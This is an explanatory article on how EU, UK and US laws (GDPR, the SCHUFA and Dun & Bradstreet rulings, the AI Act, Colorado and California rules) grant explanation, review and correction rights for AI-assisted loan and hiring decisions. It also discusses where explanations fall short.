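# How law protects rights and duties in AI-assisted decisions, and where explanation falls short

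## What is an AI-assisted decision, and why does the law ask for explanations?

An AI-assisted decision is a decision about a person in which the output of an AI system, such as a score, ranking, recommendation or classification, plays a part. Banks decide on loans this way, employers on job applications, and public agencies on benefits. Often a human takes the final step. Lawyers call a decision "solely automated" when no human has any meaningful part in it, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, has special rules for such decisions. When AI plays a part in a decision about someone, laws in the EU and the United States give that person rights to know about it, get reasons, correct wrong data, ask for a human review and obtain a remedy. Many of these rights depend on somebody being able to explain the AI output.

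Suppose a bank refuses someone a loan. A software company built the bank's scoring model by training it on the repayment records of past borrowers. Under the EU's AI Act, the software company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes providers as developers and deployers as users, and Colorado's law also uses "developer" for the provider. The bank's computer feeds the applicant's income, debts, payment history and perhaps fifty other items into the model, which returns a number, say 540. The bank's own policy is to lend only at 580 or above. A loan officer sees 540 on the screen and signs the refusal, and the bank sends a letter to the applicant, who is the affected person.

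If the applicant asks why, the officer can give the score and the cut-off. Somebody in the risk department knows why the cut-off is 580 and not 560. The provider knows what data the model was trained on and how often it erred in tests. But there may be nobody among them who knows why this particular mix of debts and payments produced a score of 540. It is also unclear how much the officer decided. The officer may be able to override the score, but people tend to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it, a habit known as automation bias.

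The applicant's rights are useful only if someone has a duty to fulfil each one. A right to reasons requires the bank to write them, and a right to meaningful human review requires it to employ a reviewer with the authority, training, information and willingness to depart from the score. Colorado's statute of May 2026 pairs rights and duties in this way. According to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, a deployer has 30 days after an adverse decision to describe in plain language what part the technology played. The affected person can ask for the personal data behind the decision, have factual errors corrected, and request a human review. The state's Attorney General enforces the statute. The provider has some duties too, since a bank would struggle to describe a model whose inner workings it has never seen.

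### What reasons are for

Courts and public agencies had legal duties to give reasons long before anyone used machine learning to score borrowers, and the American Fair Credit Reporting Act gave people rights over their credit records in 1970. When opaque models arrived, legislators turned to these existing duties to give reasons, so it helps to understand what the duties do when humans make decisions about other humans.

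Reasons in law have two layers, an explanation of the decision and a justification for it. A bank that tells an applicant "Your score was 540 and we lend from 580" has explained its refusal. To justify the refusal, it would also have to say why 580 is a fair cutoff, for instance because one in five borrowers below it fails to repay. Wasserman Rozen, Gilad-Bachrach and Elkin-Koren (2023), in *Lost in Translation*, use "reason-giving" for both layers together, and sort the purposes of reason-giving by who benefits.

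Having to explain a decision helps the decision-maker decide better. People who must write down their reasons slow down, weigh the pros and cons, and sometimes find that they cannot justify the outcome they favoured. Even the chance of being asked for reasons discourages arbitrary choices.

Explanations benefit the affected person in two ways. First, giving reasons for a refusal shows respect, because it treats the applicant as someone who can think and disagree rather than as an object to be sorted. Supreme courts publish their reasons although nobody can appeal, which suggests that this respect has some value even where it changes nothing. Second, reasons help the applicant contest the decision. The applicant can see what to challenge, such as a missed payment that belongs to a namesake, and judge whether the challenge is worth the money. Henry Friendly, an American judge, gave the statement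 of reasons special weight in a 1975 essay on what makes a hearing fair. A court that later reviews the decision can also use written reasons to retrace how the decision-maker reached it.

Giving reasons also strengthens the authority of the wider system. People accept an unwelcome decision more readily when they can see a rationale for it, and officials who must give reasons feel answerable to colleagues and critics. Reasons also guide future decisions, because the applicant learns what to change before applying again and the bank commits itself to treating the next similar applicant the same way.

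*The Case Against Explainability* (Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach, 2023) argues that explanations serve most of these purposes poorly when a machine produces the output. Having to give reasons works by putting social pressure on a person who cares about reputation and fears reversal. This fits the treatment of jurors, who give no reasons because the law restrains their judgement in another way, by making them deliberate together. These pressures don't act on a model, so having to explain its outputs does not make it more careful. The paper also doubts that a machine-made explanation shows anyone respect, and it finds that such explanations help little with contesting a decision because they seldom amount to what lawyers mean by an explanation. The one purpose they serve very well is authority, since they persuade people to trust the system whether or not it deserves trust.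 The paper concludes that regulators should reconsider the whole pursuit of explainability.

The argument is strongest for solely automated decisions. In the loan case, a duty to explain can still put pressure on people, and not only on the officer. *The Right to Explanation* (Dirutigliano and Baldini, 2025) mentions that owning a dog correlates negatively with creditworthiness. A risk manager who knows that "applicant owns a dog" may have to appear in a refusal letter has a good reason to leave dog ownership out of the model. An explanation can also help correct errors, even though the machine has no feelings. If it reveals a debt that is not the applicant's, the bank can delete the debt and run the score again. But both replies to the argument assume that the explanation is true, and Wasserman Rozen and colleagues are right about explanations that merely soothe the applicant.

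People also disagree about why contesting decisions matters. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2025 that enabling people to contest decisions is the main purpose of the GDPR's right to an explanation. Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025), in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, point out that neither the GDPR nor the AI Act states what contesting is supposed to achieve. Writing about AI in the courts, they set out rival answers. On the economic view, which they take from the American legal scholar Richard Posner, a good procedure minimises the combined cost of wrong decisions and the procedure. For example, if the bank spends €5 explaining each refusal and one explanation in 500 exposes a wrong refusal, each error found costs €2,500, so explanations are worthwhile only if a wrong refusal does more harm than that. On a rights-based view, the applicant may be owed an explanation whatever it costs.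 The economic view can therefore justify using an opaque model if it saves enough time and money, or dropping explanations for small matters, but both are harder to justify if people have a right to reasons.

### Four steps from an explanation to accountability

Explanation-based accountability means requiring a decision-maker to give reasons that the affected person or a reviewer can examine and challenge. It works only if four conditions are all met.

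1. An explanation exists. The bank may have bought a score with nothing attached to it. ADELE, a pilot system that analyses case law and predicts outcomes for Italian and Bulgarian judges, can describe how it works in general but, as Metikoš and van Domselaar report, cannot explain how it reached a particular prediction.
2. The explanation is faithful, meaning that it matches what in fact produced the output. Suppose the letter blames a short credit history when the model had really reacted to the applicant's postcode. The applicant then spends two years building up a credit history and gets the same answer.
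3. The affected person can use it. A printout of fifty weights might be perfectly accurate and still useless to nearly everyone who receives one. Dirutigliano and Baldini make the point about transparency at large: access to information gives no power to people who lack the means to interpret it and act on it.
4. Someone must answer for the decision. Otherwise the officer can point to the score, the bank to the provider, and the provider to the bank's cut-off. Even an excellent explanation changes nothing unless a reviewer, a regulator or a court has the power to undo the refusal. The same holds for public agencies, whose reasons do not secure due process on their own, Wasserman Rozen and colleagues note, without judicial review behind them.

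Success at one step does not make up for failure at another. If a law requires only that a bank send a letter, the bank can comply with one that reads well but is wrong. A reviewer with full power to reverse the refusal has little basis for deciding whether to do so if nobody can tell what determined the score.

### Why AI outputs are hard to explain, and what kinds of explanation there are

The sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three forms of opacity in 2016, and Dirutigliano and Baldini apply them to decisions about people. The first is secrecy, where the provider understands the model well enough but keeps its workings confidential to protect its intellectual property. The second is lack of expertise, since a description that a data scientist can follow means nothing to the applicant and probably little to the loan officer. The third is the model's complexity, which can prevent even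 its developers from understanding it.

These obstacles call for different remedies. A court can order a company to open its files, and an expert can translate for a layperson, but neither helps when the model is too complex for anyone to follow. Models can be hard to follow partly because machine learning finds correlations, which need not correspond to any cause that a person would recognise as a reason. For example, the way someone clicks through a website may predict repayment without anybody knowing why. Some models are easier to follow, such as a finished decision tree, where a person can trace an applicant's path through the branches. With a neural network, complete information about its operations may still not yield an explanation that a person can understand.

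One way explanations differ is in whether they cover the whole system or a single output. An explanation of the system describes how the model generally works, including what data it takes in, how developers tested it and how often it errs. The bank can publish this before anyone applies. An explanation of a single output covers this applicant's 540, so the bank can give it only afterwards. The general kind is useful to a person who wants to argue that the bank should not use the model at all. The specific kind is harder to produce, but several of the legal scholars whom Metikoš and van Domselaar cite consider it more useful for disputing a single refusal.

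How hard it is to explain a decision depends on the model. Some models are simple enough to read directly. If a scorecard adds 40 points for five years in the same job and subtracts 60 for a default, listing those points explains the score, because the model computed the score by adding them up. For a model too complex to read, engineers use post-hoc explanation, in which a separate method accounts for the output afterwards. A well-known example is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), from 2016. It makes many copies of the applicant's data with slight changes, such as a little more income or one debt fewer, and runs each copy through the model. Then it fits a much simpler model to the results. For our applicant, the simple model might show that each extra €100 of monthly income adds about 4 points and each missed payment subtracts about 25.

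Those figures describe the simple stand-in, which imitates the real model for cases close to one applicant's. It may be quite wrong for other cases, and several contradictory stand-ins can fit the same model about equally well. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin therefore prefers to call such accounts "approximations", and argues that for high-stakes decisions developers should build readable models from the start. The usual objection, that readable models predict less accurately, is true in some cases but not in others. Rudin has argued that a readable model can predict reoffending just as well, though it may cost more to develop.

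A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for the outcome to change, without describing how the model works internally. For example, with €1,000 more monthly income, the applicant would have scored 580 and got the loan. The bank finds this out by changing the inputs until the actual model gives a different outcome. The law and technology scholars Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed the method for the GDPR in a 2018 article. It gives the applicant something to aim for and lets the provider keep the model's workings secret. But there are usually many changes that would have altered the result, and somebody at the bank chooses which one goes into the letter. A counterfactual also doesn't show whether income ought to count for so much.

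### The main laws in December 2026

The AI Act imposes its main duties on high-risk AI systems. Annex III lists many high-risk uses, including hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed those duties. It has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates. Colorado and California both use the term automated decision-making technology (ADMT), and their rules start on the same day, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026). Colorado's date is less certain because a pending lawsuit by Elon Musk's AI company xAI could delay it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Crenshaw's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules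 Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026), written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, expected the final rules only shortly before the law starts.

| Law | Main subject here | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR (EU) | Solely automated decisions | Applies since May 2018 |
| AI Act (EU) | High-risk AI systems | In force; duties start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
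| Platform Work Directive (EU) | Automated decisions about platform workers | In force; deadline for national laws was 2 December 2026 |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act (US) | Principal reasons for refusing credit | In force |
| Fair Credit Reporting Act (US) | Credit reports and their correction | In force |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | ADMT in consequential decisions | Starts on 1 January 2027, unless the xAI lawsuit delays it |
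| California ADMT regulations | ADMT in significant decisions | Final; start on 1 January 2027 |

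## How much must AI contribute before the protections apply?

Each of these laws applies only once AI has contributed enough to a decision, and the threshold varies widely. Suppose an employer receives 500 applications for one post. A hiring tool ranks them, a recruiter reads the top 50 and picks someone, and the other 450 people get a rejection email. In some places, their rights depend on whether the decision rested "solely" on automated processing. In others, they depend on whether the employer took it "on the basis of" the ranking, or whether the ranking "materially influenced" it. California's test is whether the tool "substantially replaced" a human, and Britain's is whether there was "no meaningful human involvement".

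### The GDPR and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The GDPR's preamble gives the examples of automatically refusing an online credit application and recruiting online without any human intervention. The EU's Court of Justice treats the article as a prohibition, so a company can break it even if nobody objects.

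There are three exceptions. A company may automate the whole decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. A company that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person get a human to intervene, give their view and contest the decision.

An obvious way to get around the word "solely" is to have an employee approve whatever the computer proposes. Under guidelines that European data protection authorities finalised in 2018, a token gesture doesn't count as human involvement, and the person overseeing the decision needs the authority and competence to change it. The guidelines left a subtler question open, which is who has made the decision when one firm computes a score and another firm's employee acts on it.

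The Court of Justice answered this question in case C-634/21 on 7 December 2023. SCHUFA, Germany's leading credit agency, uses statistics to estimate how likely a person is to repay, based on how people with similar characteristics behaved, and sells the result to banks and other businesses. A bank refused a loan to a person whom the judgment calls OQ after SCHUFA had supplied negative information. OQ asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held and delete the entries that were wrong. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in broad terms, but refused to say which items it had used or how it weighted them, because it considered these a trade secret. It added that it only informed its customers, who made the decisions themselves. Hesse's data protection commissioner rejected OQ's complaint. OQ sued, and the administrative court in Wiesbaden asked the Court of Justice whether producing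 the score could itself fall under Article 22.

The Court held that a credit agency's score is itself an automated decision where the recipient "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person scored. Article 22 sets three conditions: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. The Court interpreted "decision" broadly to include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's computers produced the score automatically. The Wiesbaden court had found that the score had significant effects, since a low one led banks to refuse consumer loans in almost all cases.

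The Court relied heavily on what would have happened if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would have had no duties under Article 22, and OQ could not have demanded from it the information that the GDPR requires for automated decisions. The bank would have owed OQ that information but didn't have it. The Court called this a gap in legal protection and saw a risk that companies would use it to get around Article 22. It left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether a German statute on credit scoring could authorise SCHUFA's practice under one of the article's exceptions, but it had serious doubts about whether the statute was compatible with the GDPR.

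The Court didn't define "strongly". A bank that refuses 98% of people below a cut-off clearly meets the test, and one that treats the score as one of six considerations probably doesn't, but many cases fall between these two. The Court also ruled only on a case involving two separate firms. Its reasoning seems to apply to a bank whose loan officers defer to a score from the bank's own computer, though the gap in protection is smaller there because one company holds all the information.

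### Britain and California ask whether a human was really involved

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since rewritten its rules on automated decisions. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision was reached by profiling, which means automatically evaluating someone's personal characteristics. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement. The Act also lifted the old prohibition on solely automated decisions, subject to safeguards, except where sensitive data such as health records are involved. SCHUFA was decided after Brexit, so it doesn't bind British courts.

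California defines human involvement in more detail. Its regulations apply to technology that substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that the business uses the output to make a significant decision without human involvement. According to Zweifel-Keegan, a reviewer counts as human involvement only if they know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A recruiter who knows the tool well and could overrule it still fails this test if they never open a CV.

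This is a high bar for coverage. The California Privacy Protection Agency raised it in 2025 by removing draft language that also covered technology that "substantially facilitates" human decisions. Many smaller employers fall outside the rules. According to Zweifel-Keegan, a business is exempt if its annual revenue is below about $28 million, it handles the personal information of fewer than 100,000 consumers or households a year, and it earns no more than half its revenue from selling or sharing such information. Colorado's law has no such exemption and also covers nonprofits.

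### The AI Act covers decisions that humans take

The AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer makes a decision "on the basis of" a high-risk system's output. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right still applies if a human makes the final decision. Deployers must also tell people when they use a high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about them.

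The dispute therefore moves to whether the system is high-risk. Annex III lists tools that filter job applications or evaluate candidates, but Article 6(3) lets a listed system out of the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of decisions. The system has to fit one of four descriptions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as detecting duplicate applications.
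- It improves the result of work a human has already finished, such as the wording of a document.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a human properly reviews it. An example is software that checks whether a teacher's marks depart from the teacher's usual pattern.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment, such as translating documents.

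A system that profiles people always stays in the high-risk class. This matters a great deal for hiring, because ranking applicants by expected job performance is profiling on almost any reading. A tool that only sorts incoming files by language can fall outside the class.

The provider makes this assessment itself, in advance, based on the system's intended purpose, so an employer can't take a ranking tool out of the high-risk class by having its recruiters check its rankings more carefully. The provider must document the assessment, and market surveillance authorities can overrule it.

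### Colorado and "materially influence"

Colorado's current law, which the governor signed on 14 May 2026, replaces the Colorado AI Act of 2024, which the legislature postponed once and then repealed before it took effect. The 2024 Act covered systems that were a "substantial factor" in important decisions. It required developers and deployers to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, and deployers also had to assess their systems' impact. The new law drops the general duty of care and mainly requires developers to provide documentation. Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* calls developers' new obligations "decidedly narrower".

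The new trigger is still wide. Under Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, a technology materially influences a decision if its output is a "non-de minimis factor" (more than a trifling one) and affects the outcome, for instance by ranking, scoring or recommending. The technology need not involve machine learning. Any computation on personal data counts if its output helps someone decide about an individual, with exceptions such as calculators, spell-checkers and spreadsheets that a human has to analyse. The statute also excludes clerical uses, fraud prevention, advertising, and tools that people use solely to summarise, organise or present information for human review. That last exclusion may not cover a tool that ranks applications, because the statute names ranking as one of the ways an output can affect a decision.

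In August 2026 the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two tests for whether a factor is de minimis, or too small to count. Under Standard 1, a factor is de minimis only if its impact is "trifling, trivial, or incidental", however much weight other factors had. Under Standard 2, it is de minimis if it is "not a substantial factor", which may be the case when independent factors played a significantly larger role. If an employer adds an interview worth 80 points to an AI score worth 20, the AI score can easily decide who gets the job. Standard 1 would therefore cover the employer, but under Standard 2 the employer could argue that the interview mattered far more. Standard 2 brings back the "substantial factor" test of the 2024 Act, which the legislature had just replaced with a lower threshold. According to Crenshaw, writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce,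 the October interim draft adopted Standard 2.

Under both versions, an output such as a score or ranking is presumed to have materially influenced a decision if it concerned the individual, the decision-maker saw it or used it to screen the material, and the decision was consistent with it. The deployer can rebut this presumption with evidence. Most resume-ranking software can easily trigger the presumption. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* gives the example of a recruiter who looks at a ranked list and hires from the top of it.

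According to Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a newsletter for recruiters, the Attorney General adopted the rules on 19 November. In the rules' hiring example, a manager studies work samples, interviews every candidate and looks at each one's AI score. The presumption applies because the manager saw the score, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of the manager's own review. The employer can't rebut it if the manager simply hires the top name on the list. The evidence has to show that the manager independently reviewed substantial other information and had the time, authority and expertise to do so. The time requirement wasn't in the August draft and may be the hardest for recruiters to meet. A court order in xAI's lawsuit bars enforcement until two weeks after the judge's ruling, so nobody will test the rules for a while.

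### What happens to the 500 applicants

This comparison assumes that the employer is large enough for California's rules to apply, that the recruiter reads all 50 applications properly, and that each law's main duties have taken effect.

| Law | The 50 whose applications the recruiter reads | The 450 unread applicants |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Probably outside, unless the recruiter draws strongly on the ranking | Covered |
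| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | Outside | Covered |
| California | Outside | Covered |
| AI Act | Covered if the employer decides on the basis of the ranking | Covered |
| Colorado | Presumed covered if the recruiter saw the ranking, but the employer can probably rebut this | Covered, with no realistic rebuttal |

The laws differ in how they treat the 50 applicants the recruiter considered, but treat the other 450 largely alike. This is a little surprising, because an employer would naturally describe the whole process as human-led, with the tool ranking applicants and a recruiter deciding. That description is accurate only for the 50, because the ranking alone decided the outcome for everyone else, without any human forming a view of them.

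The tool alone determined whether a particular applicant ended up at 49 or 51. The employer might reply that the recruiter made a human decision by stopping at 50, but the recruiter chose that number knowing nothing about the people on either side of it. The superseded August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* had a very similar example, in which an employer uses a tool to select 10 of 87 applicants for interview and the other 77 all receive notices.

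The securities trade association SIFMA (2026) asked Colorado to recognise that automated "out-sorting for human review" does not materially influence a decision. That is reasonable when the sorting sends someone to a human who looks at the case afresh, as happens to the 50. The argument does not hold for people whom the same sorting keeps from human review.

The unread applicants also matter because mistakes about them are hard to find. Suppose the tool misreads CVs with two columns and misses ten years of someone's experience. The recruiter will quickly see the error if that person still makes the top 50, but nobody at the company will notice it if the person is ranked 310th. The employer will learn how well the person it hired does the job, and may conclude that the tool works, but it will learn nothing about the people it turned away. A right that arises only when a human has looked at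 the file would not cover the cases in which no human could have caught the mistake.

A practice can be covered and still be lawful. Under the GDPR, the employer could argue that automated sorting is necessary for entering into a contract. According to the European authorities' guidelines, this may be so for a popular employer with tens of thousands of applications. The argument is much weaker with 500, since a recruiter spending three minutes on each could read them all in 25 hours.

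### The attempt to rewrite Article 22

The European Commission proposed to change this in November 2025 in the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU data law. (The Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed parts of the AI Act, is a separate measure.) The proposal would have replaced the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision with a statement that such decisions are allowed only in the three excepted cases. It would also have made the contract exception available even if a human could have made the decision instead.

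Rewording Article 22 from a right to a conditional permission would have changed less than it seems to, because the Court already reads the article as a prohibition with exceptions, and the three exceptions would have stayed. The addition to the contract exception would have changed more. It would have made the 25 hours irrelevant, because an employer with 500 applicants, or with 30, could no longer fail the test merely because a recruiter had time to read the applications. The Commission presented the change as a clarification that would give companies legal certainty, and "necessary" has indeed been hard to apply. But the addition would have removed the main limit on the exception, which is whether a human could make the decision instead.

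Drafts in the Council, where member state governments negotiate, dropped the rewrite. The Council reached its position on the package on 21 October 2026. Any amendment needs the agreement of both the Council and the European Parliament. Until they agree, Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment apply as before.

### Should the trigger be broad or narrow?

The argument for a broad trigger starts from how easily an employer can escape a narrow one. Suppose the recruiter in our example opens each of the 450 remaining applications for ten seconds and clicks "reject". That takes 75 minutes, and the employer can now say that a human rejected everyone. This review would fail a careful test of human involvement, such as California's, but only if someone discovered how brief it was. A rejected applicant cannot know how long the recruiter spent, while the employer does or could. This is the best reason for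 a presumption like Colorado's, which puts the burden of proof on the employer.

Industry groups object that such a trigger covers far too much. CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, complained that Colorado's threshold is significantly lower than California's and warned that firms would face conflicting rules in different states. Crenshaw criticises the October version of the presumption, arguing that treating an output as influential because the decision agrees with it "conflates correlation with causation" and penalises tools for being accurate.

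This argument has some merit. Suppose a tool and a recruiter each make the right call on 90% of applicants, and their errors are unrelated. They will agree on 82% of applicants (both right on 81%, both wrong on 1%) even if the recruiter never lets the tool affect a decision. Agreement alone is therefore weak evidence of influence. But the October presumption also required that the decision-maker had reviewed the output, and people who have seen a score can't easily tell how much it swayed them. An employer that wants to prove independence can have recruiters record their own judgement before they see the score, which Standard 1 in the August notice listed as evidence against influence. This adds little work for the 50, but it would require recruiters to read the applications of the 450.

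Crenshaw also worries about incentives. If a law applies whether or not a human reviews the case, an employer gains nothing by paying for the review. This is a fair criticism of a broad trigger with no exemption for human review. The AI Act's trigger is close to this, because a ranking tool stays in the high-risk class however carefully recruiters read. The criticism is less convincing against Colorado's rules, where a genuine review rebuts the presumption.

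Broad triggers also make compliance more expensive. Under the broadest, our employer would owe a notice to nearly all of the 499 people it rejected for a single vacancy. Software can send the notices for almost nothing, but human reviews are expensive. If one in twenty of the 499 asks for a review and each takes half an hour, the employer needs about 12 hours. Crenshaw complains that the Department of Law published no quantitative estimate of compliance costs, and asks for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. The number of notices is also a problem for applicants. Someone who applies for 80 jobs and gets 79 nearly identical letters about automated technology will probably stop reading them, and so miss the one that mentions a wrong date of birth.

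Consumer advocates, by contrast, wanted stronger rules, and in October EPIC, a privacy organisation, joined two other groups in asking Colorado for them. The case for a narrow trigger is strongest for people like the 50, whose applications a competent human has read, because they gain least from a notice about the ranking. It is much weaker for the 450, and even California's rules, which industry prefers, don't exclude them.

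## What does European law entitle a person to be told?

If these laws cover a refusal, the person refused can ask for an explanation. In the EU, three laws determine what it must contain. The GDPR's rules are the oldest, and people argued about them for eight years before the Court of Justice interpreted them. Article 86 of the AI Act contains a separate right to an explanation. Since 20 November 2026, the Consumer Credit Directive has also covered loan applicants.

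### The GDPR's wording and the dispute of 2017

Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR require a company to inform people when it obtains their data, and Article 15 lets people ask at any later time what the company holds about them. If the company makes solely automated decisions covered by Article 22, all three articles entitle the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and to be told the significance and envisaged consequences of the processing. The safeguards in Article 22(3), such as human intervention, don't include an explanation. Only Recital 71 mentions one, in its list of safeguards. Recitals are the numbered paragraphs of an EU law's preamble. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but a recital can't create a duty on its own.

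In *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017), Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi concluded that people have no right to have an individual decision explained. They argued that the articles require only an explanation of how the system works in general. Under Article 13, a bank informs people when it collects their data, before it has decided anything, so it can only describe the system. Article 15 uses the same words, and "envisaged consequences" also refers to the future, so they gave it the same meaning. The only remaining basis for the right was Recital 71, which isn't binding. The European Parliament had wanted to put a right to an explanation into the article on automated decisions, but the final text left it out, which suggested that the legislators had decided against it. On this reading, the bank must tell our loan applicant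 that it scores people on income, debts and payment history, but need not explain why the applicant scored 540.

Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017) that Articles 13 to 15 already contain a right to an explanation, whatever it is called. The information must be meaningful to the person who receives it, who usually has no technical training, and must help them use their other rights. An applicant can hardly contest a score of 540 without some idea of where it came from. Selbst and Powles also thought Wachter and colleagues distinguished too sharply between explaining the system and explaining a decision. A model normally gives the same output for the same data, so an applicant who understood the model well enough could work out their own result.

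That last point holds for a scorecard with ten entries but is weaker for a complex model, because no description short enough to read would let an applicant derive the 540. Timing gives Selbst and Powles a better argument. A bank that answers an Article 15 request after refusing the loan already has the applicant's data and the result, so it has no reason to speak only in general terms. But Parliament had proposed wording that was left out of the final text, which made their position harder to defend.

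### The €10 phone contract

The Court of Justice of the European Union settled most of the dispute in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, whom the judgment calls CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated CK's creditworthiness as too low. Austria's data protection authority ordered the agency to disclose meaningful information about the logic involved. The agency sued, claiming a trade secret, and lost in October 2019. It had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the Austrian court found that nobody could understand the score from that. Yet the score it disclosed to CK indicated very good credit standing. The agency provided nothing further, and the City of Vienna, which was supposed to enforce the ruling,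 declared that the agency had done enough, so CK took the city to court.

An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought the agency had to give CK the personal data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value it had given CK on each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. To let CK check all this, the expert also wanted a list of the scores the agency had calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after it scored CK. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice how much of this the GDPR requires.

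The Court held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated decision-making worked and of the result. It reasoned that people can't properly contest a decision unless they understand the reasons for it. Selbst and Powles had made a similar argument. The Court also used Recital 71, which Wachter and colleagues had set aside as not binding, but only to interpret the words of Article 15.

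Because the Court found the right in Article 15, the applicant has to ask for the explanation, and the company normally has one month to reply. For the same reason, the right covers automated decisions that a national statute authorises, whereas the safeguards in Article 22(3) apply only to decisions based on a contract or consent. The Court ruled only on solely automated decisions, which since SCHUFA include scores that someone else relies on heavily. But Article 15 requires information about the logic "at least in those cases", so an applicant could argue that a company sometimes owes it for other decisions too.

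To decide what counts as "meaningful" information, the Court compared the GDPR's language versions. The Dutch and Portuguese words emphasise that the information is useful, the Romanian word that it is relevant, and the Spanish and Polish words that it is important. The English and German words can also mean that it is easy to understand. The Court treated these meanings as complementary, so a company can't choose only the one that suits it.

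The company must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and in plain language, and the person must be able to understand which of their data the company used. Neither a formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. An engineer could recompute the 540 from fifty weights and an equation, but our applicant would not learn from them that two missed payments made the difference. The Court added that a company must explain the calculation even if it is complex.

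The Court suggested that, for profiling like Dun & Bradstreet's, it might be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, which Wachter and Mittelstadt had helped to propose. The Court held only that the Vienna court "could" find such an explanation transparent and intelligible enough. A bank that writes only "with €1,000 more a month you would have got the loan" may not have complied, because the applicant still doesn't know what other data the bank used.

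The Vienna court had also worried that the right would be useless if CK could not check the explanation, since any company could then send a false one. The Court of Justice partly addressed this by ruling that CK can demand the credit profile the agency actually drew up for the phone operator, and that the agency must explain why that profile differs from the flattering score. A false explanation also breaks the law, because it doesn't describe what the agency did. But the Court did not give CK a general right to the means of checking, such as the list of other people's scores, so applicants often can't tell whether the explanation they receive is true.

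### When the company claims a trade secret

SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet both cited trade secrets when they declined to reveal more. Under EU law, information is a trade secret if it is not generally known, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A scoring formula can easily meet these conditions. Under Recital 63 of the GDPR, a person's access to their data should not harm trade secrets, but trade secrets do not justify refusing all information.

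The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that if a company believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or somebody else's personal data, it must give the material to the data protection authority or a court. The authority or court, not the company, then weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the applicant may see, which can be everything, a part or nothing beyond the basic explanation. Austria had a statute that generally ruled out access when it would compromise a trade secret. The Court held that the GDPR does not allow such a rule, because a member state can't decide the outcome in advance.

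This is a clear improvement for applicants, if they are persistent enough to use it. CK was still in court over a €10 contract more than five years after winning in 2019. But companies and applicants may clash over secrets less often than these cases suggest, because the Court requires only a fairly modest explanation. A bank can name the data it used and state what would have changed the result without revealing any of its fifty weights. SCHUFA, which kept even its choice of data secret, would now have to defend that secrecy before an authority or a court. It would struggle to do so, because knowing which data a company used is the core of the explanation.

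### Article 86 of the AI Act

In June 2023, the European Parliament added the right that became Article 86 of the AI Act. Neither the Commission's proposal nor the Council's position had anything like it. Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025), in *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, a legal opinion for Austria's social affairs ministry, describe it as the only individual right in the strict sense in an Act otherwise mostly about product safety. They are not quite neutral about it, because Wendehorst had recommended such rights in an earlier opinion for the ministry. The official text, in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, is one long sentence followed by two short limits.

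Article 86 of the AI Act gives the right to an explanation to "any affected person" and places the duty to provide it on the deployer. Our loan applicant would therefore ask the bank, not the software company that built the model. Where a bank buys a score from a credit agency, the GDPR, as interpreted in SCHUFA, lets the applicant ask the agency, but under Article 86 the bank has to answer. The bank will need a contract that obliges its supplier to help. Article 86 sets no deadline for the answer.

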